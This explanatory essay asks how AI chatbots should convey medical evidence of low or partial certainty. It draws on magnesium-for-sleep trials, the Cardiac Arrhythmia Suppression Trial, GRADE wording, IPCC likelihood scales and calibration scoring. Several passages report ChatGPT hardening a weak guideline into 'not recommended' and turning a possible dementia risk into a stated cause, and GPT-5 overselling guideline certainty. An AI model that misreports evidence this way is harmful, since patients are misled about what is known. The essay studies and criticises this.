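# How AI systems should answer medical and scientific questions when the evidence is partial

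## What partial evidence is and how a narrow finding becomes broad advice

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer many questions about health and science. Some of these questions have only partial evidence behind them, meaning findings that are real but too few, too narrow or too indirect to settle what the person wants to know. For example, a substance might calm nerve cells in a dish, a drug might improve a laboratory reading, or a small trial might go well in one group of patients. A model answering such a question can overstate what researchers know, or qualify a useful finding so heavily that the reader learns nothing from it. People who study the problem disagree about what a good answer would look like.

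"Should I take magnesium to sleep better?" is a typical question of this sort. In *Using magnesium supplements for sleep is all the rage. What to know*, Rogers (2026) reported for CNN that wellness influencers promote the mineral in drinks such as the "sleepy girl mocktail". Scientists have studied it in several ways, and the results do not all agree.

### The kinds of evidence

Laboratory and animal studies provide mechanistic evidence, which is evidence about how a cause would produce an effect. For example, magnesium blocks the NMDA receptor, a docking site through which nerve cells excite one another, and strengthens the signals of GABA, a chemical that calms them. Older people also tend to be low on magnesium, which may disturb melatonin and cortisol, two hormones involved in sleep. *Emerging Perspectives on Platelet-Activating Factor in Relation to Magnesium Levels*, a review of magnesium's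 role in disease, presents this pathway as a proposal with limited evidence. Even a well-established mechanism wouldn't show how large the effect is, because other processes in the body may cancel it.

In observational studies, researchers record what people do and how they fare, without assigning anyone a treatment. *Magnesium and Zinc Are Associated with Sleep Quality in Saudi Adults* reports that people with less magnesium in their blood or diet slept worse. *Magnesium supplements, sleep quality, and nocturnal leg cramps* reports no link between taking supplements and sleeping well. Neither result can establish cause. As the sleep physician Muhammad Rishi told National Geographic, people who choose supplements or magnesium-rich food may also exercise more. Lopresti and Smith (2026) note in *The effects of magnesium L-threonate (Magtein®) on cognitive performance and sleep quality* that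 disturbed sleep can deplete magnesium, so poor sleep may be the cause of low magnesium rather than the result.

A randomised trial lets chance decide who gets the treatment, so that on average the groups differ in nothing else. In a double-blind trial, neither the participants nor the researchers know who is taking the placebo, an inactive look-alike. This control also makes the finding narrow, because a trial tests particular people on a particular dose for a particular time.

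A systematic review gathers, appraises and combines all the research on one question by a stated method. Reviewers often use a scheme called GRADE to rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Certainty here means how sure one can be that the true effect is close to the estimate. Pooling small trials gives a more precise estimate but does not correct flaws that the trials share.

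### What the magnesium trials found

Mah and Pitre (2021), in *Oral magnesium supplementation for insomnia in older adults*, looked for every randomised trial on the subject and found three, with 151 participants in total. Their best-known result is that people on magnesium fell asleep 17.36 minutes sooner than people on placebo. That number comes from only two of the trials, with 55 people, and its 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of effects compatible with the data) runs from about 7 to 27 minutes. One of these trials enrolled 46 people in Iran and lasted eight weeks, and the other gave magnesium to 12 healthy volunteers in Germany for 20 days. Total sleep time rose by 16 minutes, but the interval ran from 6 minutes less sleep to 38 minutes more.

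The remaining trial was the largest, with 100 participants in the United States. On a standard sleep questionnaire, the placebo group improved by 4.1 points and the magnesium group by 3.4, which Mah and Pitre counted as no effect. They judged two of the three trials to be at high risk of bias and rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low for every outcome.

Newer trials have been larger and have found small effects. Schuster, Cycelskij and colleagues (2025), in *Magnesium Bisglycinate Supplementation in Healthy Adults Reporting Poor Sleep*, randomised 155 German adults aged 18 to 65 to 250 mg of magnesium a day or placebo for four weeks. An earlier trial in older people had suggested an effect of 0.69 standard deviations. Schuster and colleagues planned their trial around a more cautious 0.45 and found 0.20. On a 28-point scale of insomnia severity, scores fell by 3.9 points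 with magnesium and 2.3 with placebo, so the placebo group improved more than half as much as the magnesium group. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and none of the secondary measures, which included two other sleep scales, showed a significant difference. People who ate little magnesium seemed to benefit more, but that finding relied on a rough, unvalidated diet questionnaire.

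Lopresti and Smith gave 100 adults aged 18 to 45 either a different magnesium compound or placebo for six weeks. The magnesium group reported less daytime trouble from poor sleep, but did not report less disturbed or more restorative sleep. All participants wore sleep-tracking rings, which showed no difference in sleep between the groups.

Lopresti also led the most recent systematic review, which covers 12 placebo-controlled trials. *Magnesium and sleep* (Nicolle, 2026) reported in October that the reviewers found the evidence inconsistent and of low certainty. They said some groups may benefit modestly, but they did not support magnesium as a routine treatment for insomnia.

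### How a claim widens

A finding's scope is the people, doses, outcomes, settings and period to which it applies. In the headline result of 2021, 55 older adults in two trials fell asleep about 17 minutes sooner on magnesium oxide than on placebo, over 20 days to eight weeks, though the evidence is of low certainty. "Magnesium helps you sleep" overgeneralises that result because its scope is wider than the evidence supports. Writers usually reach such a claim by dropping one limit at a time, and each omission looks harmless.

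When a narrow finding becomes broad advice, the first detail dropped is often that the evidence came from animals. Lopresti and Smith cite animal studies for the idea that magnesium L-threonate, the compound in their trial, raises magnesium levels in the brain. Rogers states the same idea as a fact about the supplement, without mentioning the animals.

A finding about one group of people is then applied to everyone. The Iranian trial excluded people with kidney disease, heart failure or psychiatric disorders. Schuster and colleagues excluded people who regularly took antidepressants, beta-blockers or sedatives, and four in five of their participants were women. Almost no one in these trials resembled a man with depression who might ask a chatbot about magnesium.

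Advice can also cover a broader outcome than the one a study measured. In the German trial, the 12 volunteers had somewhat more slow-wave sleep, the deep stage visible in recordings of brain activity, while taking magnesium. Slow-wave sleep is a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for the result patients care about. Mah and Pitre marked this finding down because there is little evidence that more slow-wave sleep relieves insomnia symptoms. A headline about "deeper sleep" would leave out that doubt.

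Broad advice also easily leaves out the dose and how long people took it. The daily amount of magnesium in these trials ranged from 145 mg to 729 mg, in four different compounds. None of the trials described above lasted longer than eight weeks, so they did not test taking a capsule every night for years. The dose also matters for safety. NCCIH's *In the News*, a page from the US government's centre for research on complementary medicine, warns that high intakes can cause diarrhoea and cramps, and that extreme intakes can cause an irregular heartbeat.

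The last step, from "this happened" to "you should", differs in kind from the others because advice requires a judgement about costs, harms and alternatives, which no trial result contains. Mah and Pitre take this step within two sentences. They call the literature "substandard" for well-informed recommendations, then conclude that, since magnesium is cheap and widely available, the trial evidence may support taking it. A low price is a good reason to try something, but it doesn't strengthen the trial evidence, and their wording conflates the two. The safety part of their argument has even less support, because only one of the three trials reported on side effects (soft stools, in every participant).

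Clinicians give different advice based on much the same evidence. Cleveland Clinic's *Does Magnesium Help You Sleep Better?* (2026) says proven sleep habits may be the better place to start. In Mayo Clinic Press' *Magnesium for sleep*, Dr Millstine recommends that people who sleep badly and are at risk of deficiency try magnesium, often nightly for three months. *The Circadian Diet in Age-Related Neurodegeneration* warns against turning the dose from one small insomnia trial into a routine recommendation for all older patients.

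A finding can be broadened without carelessness or a commercial motive. In *Generalization bias in science*, Peters, Krauss and Braganza argue that scientists tend to generalise beyond their samples automatically, often without intending to. If they are right, many claims have already been broadened in the research papers, before a journalist or a language model repeats them.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

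A widened claim about magnesium probably wastes a few capsules, but one in cardiology in the 1980s led to deaths. After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) recall in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that these beats are a risk factor for cardiac death and that doctors often treated them with drugs. Doctors reasoned that since extra beats go with sudden death and the drugs suppress them, the drugs should prevent sudden death.

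The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this with three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators had recruited 2,309 patients by the end of March 1989 and first tried the drugs on them openly. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 patients (75%). Only these patients went on to the randomised comparison with placebo, so the surrogate outcome had already improved in all of them.

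After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), against 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The drugs were meant to prevent arrhythmia deaths and non-fatal cardiac arrests, but there were 33 of these events on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. The final count, which NEJM Journal Watch (1991) summarised, was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one additional death for every 21 patients treated. The trial continued with moricizine until August 1991, when the investigators stopped that part too because of excess deaths, according to Veeva's copy of the registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

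Extra beats did predict death, and the drugs did suppress them, as the original argument assumed. Its conclusion was wrong because the drugs also affected the heart in some other way, which the investigators could not identify even in their final report.

Doctors would probably not have noticed the harm from treating their own patients. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), 90% of patients on the active drugs were alive after one year of treatment, compared with 95% on placebo. A doctor with ten patients on flecainide would have seen about nine of them survive the year, and would have had no matching untreated patients to compare them with. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) reports that even the drug companies' records, which covered more than 3,000 patients, had given no indication of the danger.

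The CAST investigators advised against encainide and flecainide only for patients with few or no symptoms from their extra beats after a heart attack, and wrote that nobody knew whether the results applied to other patients. Concluding from CAST that heart rhythm drugs in general kill people would be as bad an overgeneralisation as the one doctors had once made from the suppression of extra beats.

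### How common partial evidence is

One famous disaster does not show that medicine usually works this way, as critics of such examples have pointed out. For *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective* (2022), Howick, Koletsi and colleagues therefore drew a random 35% of the reviews published between January 2008 and March 2021 by Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health care. They kept the 1,567 interventions that had been compared with placebo, no treatment or usual care and whose evidence reviewers had rated with GRADE.

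For 158 of the interventions (10.1%), the first-listed main outcome had high-certainty evidence. Only 87 of these (5.6% of all interventions) also had a statistically significant benefit and a favourable verdict from the reviewers. Another 31 had high-certainty evidence on a different main outcome. Among the rest, the best grade on any outcome was moderate for 30.1% of all interventions, low for 34.0% and very low for 23.8%. More than half of the interventions therefore had nothing better than low-certainty evidence, as is the case with magnesium for sleep. The reviews gave figures on harms for only 36.8% of the interventions.

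These proportions depend on the Cochrane reviewers' judgement, and they describe the treatments that researchers chose to review rather than the care that patients typically receive. Nearly nine in ten interventions had no high-certainty evidence on any outcome, in either direction, so many of them may work, although a hasty reader could take the paper's title to mean that most treatments fail.

### Two kinds of doubt

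A model's answer about whether magnesium helps people sleep can be uncertain for two unrelated reasons. The model may have its facts wrong, for example by misremembering how many people took part in a trial or inventing a trial outright. Checking the source resolves this kind of uncertainty. Or the model may have every fact right while the science remains unsettled, which only further research can resolve. Even a model that had read every published paper on magnesium would not know whether the supplement helps a particular person sleep.

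A model's uncertainty about what a study reported can differ from the uncertainty in the evidence itself. A model might be unsure whether 56 or 63 patients died on the drugs in CAST (both numbers are correct, one from the preliminary report and one from the final analysis), although the trial left little doubt that the drugs were harmful for those patients. A model can also give the 17.36 minutes to the second decimal place, and a reader may mistake that precision for settled knowledge. "I'm not sure" is a poor answer in either case, because the reader can't tell whether to look up the study or wait for a better one.

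An unsettled claim has not been disproved. Lopresti, whose review found too little support for routine use of magnesium, told Nicolle, "Our review doesn't establish that magnesium is ineffective." A model that summarised his review as "magnesium doesn't work" would also be overgeneralising, in the sceptical direction.

There are three main views of what the model should do instead. The first is that the firmness of its wording should match the graded certainty of the evidence, so it should present a low-certainty finding about magnesium tentatively. The second is that the model should estimate the probability that magnesium will help, counting mechanisms as evidence along with the trials. Its estimates should be calibrated, so that claims it gives a 70% chance turn out to be true about 70% of the time. The third is that the model should start from the person's decision and provide whatever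 would help a poor sleeper choose well, including the price, the risks and the alternatives.

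## The view that wording should match the graded certainty of the evidence

Professional reviewers of medical evidence already have a vocabulary for partial findings, and supporters of this view want language models to adopt it. A model answering the magnesium question would then express the same certainty as a careful reviewer who had read the trials. The case draws on work by the GRADE Working Group, which designed the grading scheme, and Cochrane, which requires its reviewers to grade their evidence. Guideline authors have added to the case by examining how chatbots relay their recommendations.

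In *From clinical guidelines to patients*, Kabiri, Salehi-Pourmehr and Hajebrahimi (2026) describe asking ChatGPT to rewrite an overactive bladder guideline for patients. Their research centre in Iran had adapted the guideline, so they knew what each sentence was meant to convey. The new text was much easier to read, but some of the advice had changed. The guideline described the evidence for supplements and herbal medicines as weak, but ChatGPT wrote that supplements are not recommended. The guideline also asked clinicians to mention a possible risk of dementia with anticholinergic drugs, which calm the bladder, and ChatGPT wrote that these drugs cause dementia.

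Two sentences from one document show how a model can cover the right topics and still misinform a patient, though they can't show how often this happens. On this view, "may" and "weak evidence" are part of the finding, so a model that drops them misreports it, just as it would by changing the dose.

Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026) found in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* that GPT-5 reproduced guidelines' advice more reliably than their caution. They note that guideline panels word weak recommendations cautiously on purpose, to leave room for clinical judgement and for patients who want different things. They argue that a doctor who ignores that caution affects one practice, whereas a popular chatbot could turn the same weak recommendation into a firm instruction worldwide.

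### How reviewers grade evidence

More than 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization, have adopted the method, which Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook. Reviewers grade each outcome separately, because the same studies can measure one thing well and another badly. For example, nine studies tested compression stockings on long flights. Reviewers had high certainty that the stockings prevent symptomless blood clots in the legs, reducing cases from about 10 per 1,000 lower-risk travellers to about 1. They had only low certainty that the stockings reduce swelling, because the researchers used an unvalidated scale and the people scoring it knew who had worn stockings.

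Reviewers initially rate evidence from randomised trials as high certainty and evidence from observational studies as low, because the groups being compared in observational studies may differ in hidden ways. They then look for five kinds of problem. A serious problem usually lowers the rating by one level, and a very serious one can lower it by two.

- **Risk of bias:** researchers ran the studies in a way that could distort the result, for instance by losing track of many participants.
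- **Inconsistency:** the studies disagree widely and nobody can explain why.
- **Indirectness:** the studies addressed a somewhat different question from the one at hand.
- **Imprecision:** few people took part or few events occurred, so the confidence interval is wide.
- **Publication bias:** unfavourable studies probably exist but never appeared in print.

Reviewers can rarely prove publication bias, so they look for warning signs. Schünemann and colleagues cite as an example 14 studies of flavonoids, a group of plant compounds, for haemorrhoids. The studies reported large benefits, but they included only 1,432 patients in total, and sponsors were heavily involved.

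Reviewers can also raise a grade, which they do almost only for observational studies. One reason is a large effect. If a treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, hidden differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the whole effect, so reviewers may add one level, or two for a fivefold change. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of sudden infant death, where the odds were about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs.

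A dose-response gradient, in which a larger dose goes with a larger effect, can also raise the grade, but it can mislead. Several studies found such a gradient between coffee and pancreatic cancer. Smoking turned out to explain the gradient, because people who smoked more also drank more coffee.

The remaining reason applies when every plausible bias would have hidden the effect. Studies covering 38 million patients found higher death rates in for-profit hospitals, even though those hospitals probably treated healthier and better-insured people. Core GRADE, a simplified 2025 version of the scheme, leaves this reason out.

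The result is one of four levels. *Navigation Support during Transitions in Care for Persons with Complex Care Needs* reprints the working group's definitions, which describe how far the true effect may be from the estimate rather than the probability that the treatment works. At high certainty, reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. At moderate certainty, they think it is close but accept that it could be substantially different. At low certainty, the true effect may be substantially different, and at very low certainty it probably is.

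### Mechanisms, animal studies and surrogate outcomes

Indirectness is the part of GRADE that deals with scope. Reviewers specify the people, treatment, comparison and outcome of interest, then check how far the studies differ from them. In *Core GRADE 5*, Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025) don't usually lower the grade when participants were older or had a different ethnic background, since the relative effect of a treatment seldom varies much with such characteristics. A magnesium trial in older adults can therefore provide some evidence about its effects in a 40-year-old.

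They are much stricter about surrogate outcomes, because treatments that improved a surrogate have so often disappointed when researchers measured what patients care about. Relying on a surrogate lowers the certainty rating by one or two levels, depending on how likely a change in the surrogate is to bring a change in the patient's outcome. For example, a drug that corrects blood calcium and phosphate in people with kidney failure might prevent fractures, but the evidence for this is very indirect, so its rating drops two levels. Bone density is a better guide to fractures, so the rating for a trial measuring it might drop only one.

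This scheme gives evidence about mechanisms no starting grade. Graders use it to judge how well a finding applies to a case that no study has tested, and Guyatt and colleagues call such reasoning "less secure" than direct evidence. It can still decide a recommendation. In 2020 and 2021, trials showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from covid-19, and the World Health Organization recommended them. The omicron variant then changed the part of the virus that the antibodies bind to, and in laboratory tests the antibodies neutralised the variant far less well. Nobody had run trials against the new variant, but the guideline panel decided that the old trials were now very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against the drugs.

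The studies behind magnesium L-threonate are indirect evidence about human sleep, because they involved animals and measured magnesium in the brain. If they were the only evidence, a grader would almost certainly rate the certainty of the compound's effect on human sleep as very low. Guyatt and colleagues still prefer very low certainty evidence to none, and criticise guideline panels that report "no evidence" when they mean no direct evidence. But Guyatt and colleagues also cite the misguided enthusiasm for hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin early in the pandemic as a warning about how little such evidence can support.

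### Why the recommendation gets its own grade

GRADE panels rate the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence, because being sure about an effect isn't enough to decide what someone should do. Even when it is certain that a cancer drug prolongs life and causes serious harm, patients who know both facts can reasonably choose differently. Panels weigh benefits against harms and burdens, and consider the certainty of the evidence and what patients value (Guyatt, 2025, *Core GRADE 7*). A strong recommendation means that the benefits clearly outweigh the drawbacks. When the balance is less clear, the panel makes a conditional, or weak, recommendation.

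Panels rate the certainty of evidence and the strength of a recommendation separately, but they normally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* lists five exceptional situations, such as a threat to life. For a chatbot, the separation means that "this probably works" and "you should take it" are different claims that each need their own support.

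### The standard phrases

Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2019), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, turned the levels into sentences. A reviewer picks the certainty, judges the size of the effect from the best estimate, and reads off the wording. For a treatment that reduces some symptom, the main options are these:

| Certainty | Moderate reduction | Small but important reduction | Little or no effect |
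|---|---|---|---|
| High | "reduces" | "reduces slightly" | "results in little to no difference" |
| Moderate | "probably reduces" or "likely reduces" | "probably reduces slightly" | "probably results in little to no difference" |
| Low | "may reduce" or "the evidence suggests" | "may reduce slightly" | "may result in little to no difference" |
| Very low | "the evidence is very uncertain" | the same | the same |

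The size of a benefit and the certainty of the evidence for it vary independently, so a large benefit can rest on poor evidence. Reviewers are supposed to judge size in absolute terms. A treatment that cuts hip fractures by 16% prevents about 3 fractures per 1,000 people if 20 of them would otherwise have had one, and 32 if 200 would have.

Cochrane's handbook illustrates the phrases with a question a parent might ask a chatbot, whether probiotics prevent the diarrhoea that antibiotics can cause. In children under five, about 22% had diarrhoea without probiotics and 9% with them. The evidence was of moderate certainty, so probiotics "probably" help. In older children, the rates were about 11% without probiotics and 9% with them, and the certainty was low, so probiotics only "may" help. A model that used these sentences would convey the scope, direction and certainty of the finding in a few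 words.

Santesso and colleagues developed the wording through workshops and a survey of 110 people, most of them specialists in research methods. Nearly all who answered agreed that a statement should convey both size and certainty. They were less happy with the words for low certainty. More than half rejected "suggests", though it stayed on the list, and half rejected "appears", which some thought sounded supernatural. Some pointed out that "may" could mean "may or may not". Only 13% described themselves mainly as readers of reviews, so the survey established which wording experts would accept but not whether patients understand it, which other studies have had to test.

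Sometimes nobody can tell whether a service does more good than harm. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel that advises on screening and other preventive care, gives such services an I statement. *Grade Definitions*, published by USPSTF, explains that this means "current evidence is insufficient to assess the balance of benefits and harms", because studies are missing, poor or in conflict. To recommend against a service (grade D), the panel needs moderate or high certainty that it has no net benefit or does net harm. ChatGPT's sentence about bladder supplements in effect turned an I statement into a grade D. USPSTF wants patients who are offered a service with an I statement to understand the uncertainty, and a chatbot could convey that in one sentence.

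### Two scales for climate science

Other sciences also have to match their wording to their evidence, and climate science has the best-known system for doing so. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, asks its authors to use two scales, confidence and likelihood. For confidence, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into a level from very low to very high. Likelihood terms stand for probabilities, so "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Authors generally use these terms only when they have enough confidence in the research to estimate a probability.

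In its 2021 report, the panel used both scales for climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Its best estimate was 3°C, with a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C. The panel had high confidence in the lower end of that range but only medium confidence in the upper end, a difference that a single scale would have hidden. It had low confidence in past trends in tornadoes because good records don't go back far enough. This rating reflects the limits of the records, and tornadoes may well have changed.

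A model that borrowed from both fields would have to be careful with the word "likely", which has a numerical meaning for the IPCC but in GRADE marks moderate certainty with no number attached. Someone who asks a chatbot about sea levels and then about statins could see the word used in both senses.

### Grading the magnesium evidence

Mah and Pitre's 17-minute result comes from two randomised trials, so it starts at high certainty. Mah and Pitre judged at least one of the trials to be at high risk of bias, and a grader could reasonably lower the certainty to moderate for that. The two trials had only about a third as many people as Schuster and colleagues later randomised, so the grade drops another level for imprecision, to low. The participants' age is not a strong reason to lower it further.

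The evidence on total sleep time is weaker. The same concern about bias applies, and the confidence interval includes both a slight loss of sleep and a sizeable gain. A grader who judged that imprecision very serious would rate the certainty very low. Certainty is also very low for slow-wave sleep, because it is a surrogate outcome and was measured in a tiny group.

For insomnia symptoms, the trial by Schuster and colleagues is better evidence. Downgrading it one level for imprecision would leave it at moderate certainty, but low is the safer grade because not all of its sleep scales showed a benefit and Lopresti's review rated the wider body of evidence as low.

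The observational studies start at low and have nothing to lift them. The proposed mechanism makes a benefit plausible but doesn't add a level. As for advice, low certainty would normally allow at most a conditional recommendation, and Lopresti's team did not support routine use. Someone who holds this view might therefore want the model to answer:

> Magnesium supplements may help you fall asleep somewhat sooner and may ease insomnia slightly, but the evidence is of low certainty because the trials were small and short, and their results were not all consistent. The evidence on whether magnesium makes you sleep longer is very uncertain. Reviewers do not recommend it as a routine treatment for insomnia, although nobody has shown that it doesn't work.

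This is barely longer than the average supplement advert, and a reader who doubts any part of it can ask which problem lowered the evidence's grade.

### Objections and replies

Careful graders can disagree about the same evidence. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues describe three review teams that required one, two and three serious flaws, respectively, before rating a study at high risk of bias. They think the right threshold may be impossible to settle, because nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias. They also report that reviewers using Cochrane's current tool for judging trials often reach different answers. Even reviewers trained in careful wording make mistakes. *Beyond statistical significance* examined 2,337 Cochrane reviews and found 139 cases in which authors emphasized a difference that was not statistically significant, and in about a quarter of those cases they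 stated it as fact.

Defenders answer that GRADE is meant to make judgement visible, not to remove it. Reviewers have to record why they lowered a grade, so a critic can dispute one step without rejecting the rest. Santesso and colleagues also treat certainty as a continuum and let authors choose wording from either side when a rating is borderline. If two graders disagreed over whether the evidence on magnesium was of low or very low certainty, one would write "may help" and the other "the evidence is very uncertain", but neither would write "helps".

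This reply is weaker for surrogate outcomes, where the grade depends on beliefs that are themselves in doubt. If reviewers had graded the heart rhythm drugs in 1986, before the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, and had shared the common belief that suppressing extra heartbeats would prevent deaths, they might have lowered the certainty rating by only one level. The standard wording would then have been that the drugs "probably" reduce deaths. A footnote would have named the assumption, which is more than most patients were told at the time, but the wording would still have been badly wrong. Graders are now advised to be more cautious about surrogates, partly because of failures like this one, but they still have to guess how well a new surrogate predicts the outcome that matters to patients.

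Another difficulty is that most everyday questions have no published grade. No panel has assessed whether magnesium glycinate helps a shift worker who already takes melatonin. A model could look for the nearest graded question and state how it differs, as Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues ask guideline panels to do with indirect evidence. It could also work through the five problems itself. But Cochrane prefers two people to grade independently and then agree, and when a chatbot writes "low certainty evidence" after a few seconds, readers may think its guess came from a similar process. The model would be more honest if it attributed a published grade to the reviewers who gave it and presented any other grade as its own estimate.

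Readers may also take "low certainty" to mean "does not work". ChatGPT made much the same mistake with the bladder guideline, so a tired person could plausibly make it too. Supporters reply that the standard phrases prevent this misreading better than a label alone. "May ease insomnia slightly" gives the direction and size of the effect, while "little to no difference" is reserved for treatments that seem not to help. An answer can also give the reason for the doubt, since "the trials were small" is hard to mistake for "the trials failed".

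Even if every reader understood the phrases perfectly, the scheme could still hide differences between treatments. A model that followed it would answer "may" or "very uncertain" for more than half of the interventions in Howick and colleagues' sample of Cochrane reviews. Some of those treatments have a sound mechanism and several small trials pointing the same way, while others have little more than one flawed study. A well-informed person would give them quite different odds of working, but the model would use the same wording for any that shared a grade and an estimated effect.

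## The view that an answer should give a calibrated probability and count mechanisms as evidence

Someone who asks whether magnesium will help them sleep wants to know, among other things, how likely it is to help. Supporters of this view want a model to give its own best estimate of that probability from everything it has learned. Trials would usually count most, but laboratory studies, animal results and the track record of similar treatments would count too. Two treatments with the same GRADE rating might then get different probabilities, such as 70% and 10%.

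The case for this view comes from several groups of people, not all of whom know each other's work. Forecasting researchers have developed ways to check how good stated probabilities are. A group of philosophers has argued that evidence about mechanisms should be considered alongside evidence from trials. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has asked for something similar in the document that describes how its models should behave.

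That document is Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses in training. In the version online in June 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to have calibrated uncertainty based on good evidence and argument, even where official scientific or government bodies disagree, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic also treats deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or to placate someone, as a breach of honesty.

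Under that clause, a model whose own estimate was 85% would understate its confidence if it wrote "may help" just because a panel had graded the evidence as low. But the clause does not require numbers or mention mechanisms, so careful wording without a number could satisfy it. Anthropic also wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views because it talks to so many people, so a model that departed from official advice would have good reason to say so and explain why.

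### How to score a stated probability

Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the claims turn out to be true. Checking this requires many claims whose truth later research has settled. If a model gives a treatment a 70% chance of working and the treatment fails, that one failure doesn't show the estimate was wrong.

Suppose a model has made ten such claims about treatments. It gave five of them a 90% chance of being true, and four were. It gave the other five a 60% chance, and two were true. The model was overconfident in both groups.

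Expected calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy, with zero meaning perfect calibration. The scorer groups the claims by stated confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of true claims, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Here the gaps are 10 and 20 percentage points and the groups are the same size, so the error is 15 points, or 0.15.

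The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950 for weather forecasts. The scorer counts a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, subtracts that number from the stated probability, squares the difference and averages the squares over all the claims. A claim given 90% adds 0.01 to the total if it is true and 0.81 if it is false. The ten claims add up to 2.25, which gives a Brier score of 0.225. Lower is better, and a model that always said 50% would score 0.25.

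The same ten claims would have produced different scores if the model had stated other probabilities:

| Stated probabilities | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for the first five, 60% for the rest | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| 80% for the first five, 40% for the rest | 0 | 0.20 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 |

A model that assigns 60% to every claim looks perfectly calibrated, because six of the ten claims are true. But its answers don't help a reader choose between treatments, and its Brier score is the worst of the three. Supporters therefore want a model to be calibrated and also to give higher probabilities to treatments that work than to those that don't.

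The Brier score has another property that matters for honesty. If a model's real estimate is *q* and it states *p*, its expected score is:

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first part doesn't depend on what the model states, and the second is zero only when *p* equals *q*. A model whose estimate is 30% loses an extra 0.04 on average if it states 50% to sound balanced, or 10% to sound sceptical.

Ten claims are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few to judge a model's calibration. Even if a model's 80% claims were perfectly calibrated, exactly four in a set of five would come true only about 41% of the time. The scorer also has to decide what would make a claim true. "Magnesium helps you sleep" can't be scored until someone specifies how much it helps, in whom and compared with what. Supporters think this is an advantage, because the model has to specify the claim's scope before it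 can give a number. The case for wanting good numbers doesn't depend on whether today's models give them, which is an empirical question.

### Why mechanisms might count

Evidence-based medicine has reasons to be wary of mechanisms. *The state of mechanistic research in the evidence‐based medicine era* explains that the field's founders wanted doctors to judge treatments by what happened to patients, such as whether they died or went back to hospital, instead of by theories of how the treatments should work.

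Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that this leaves out something scientists need. Their position has since grown into a theory called Evidential Pluralism, whose medical branch is called EBM+. Shan and Williamson (2025), in *Precis of Evidential Pluralism in the Social Sciences*, state the theory as two theses. The first is that to establish that one thing causes another, researchers normally have to establish both that the two are correlated in the right way and that a suitable mechanism links them. The second is that researchers assessing a causal claim should consider both studies of the correlation and studies of the mechanism, where these exist.

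*Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* (Jones, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), which Williamson co-wrote, defends the theory. It starts from the point that a correlation has many possible explanations. People who take a supplement may sleep better because it works, because they were healthier to begin with, or by chance. If the supplement does work, some chain of events in the body must lead from the capsule to better sleep and be strong enough to explain the size of the benefit. Researchers can test the steps in that chain directly.

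Trials and laboratory studies also tend to go wrong in different ways. Laboratory studies can miss a process that cancels the effect in a living person, while a trial's result may come from bias or luck. Jones and colleagues therefore compare the two to witnesses who make up for each other's weaknesses.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer already works roughly like this. Separate groups of experts review the human studies, animal experiments and mechanistic evidence on whether something causes cancer, then meet to agree on an overall classification. Critics have said that the process produces false alarms. Jones and colleagues cite the reply that the agency has classified only a minority of the exposures it has reviewed as at least probable causes. That shows restraint, but not that the agency was right about that minority.

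Taken strictly, Evidential Pluralism requires more than GRADE does, since even an excellent set of trials would not normally establish a benefit without evidence of a mechanism. In *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, the philosopher Howick (2011) argues that this requirement is a mistake. Doctors used aspirin for a century before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully understand general anaesthesia.

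Both sides cite Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century doctor whose comparisons indicated that antiseptic procedures would prevent deadly fevers after childbirth. His colleagues rejected the finding, arguably because they had no germ theory to explain it. Russo and Williamson treat this as a sign that establishing a cause in medicine requires a mechanism. Howick replies that mothers and babies died while doctors waited for a mechanism.

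Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, found Russo and Williamson's thesis ambiguous and thought two weaker versions worth supporting, but not the stronger ones. A model that gives probabilities can avoid much of this dispute because it doesn't have to declare anything "established". A good mechanism can raise the model's estimate without being required. Howick himself says it may be acceptable to hold that a finding is less likely to be spurious when both kinds of evidence support it.

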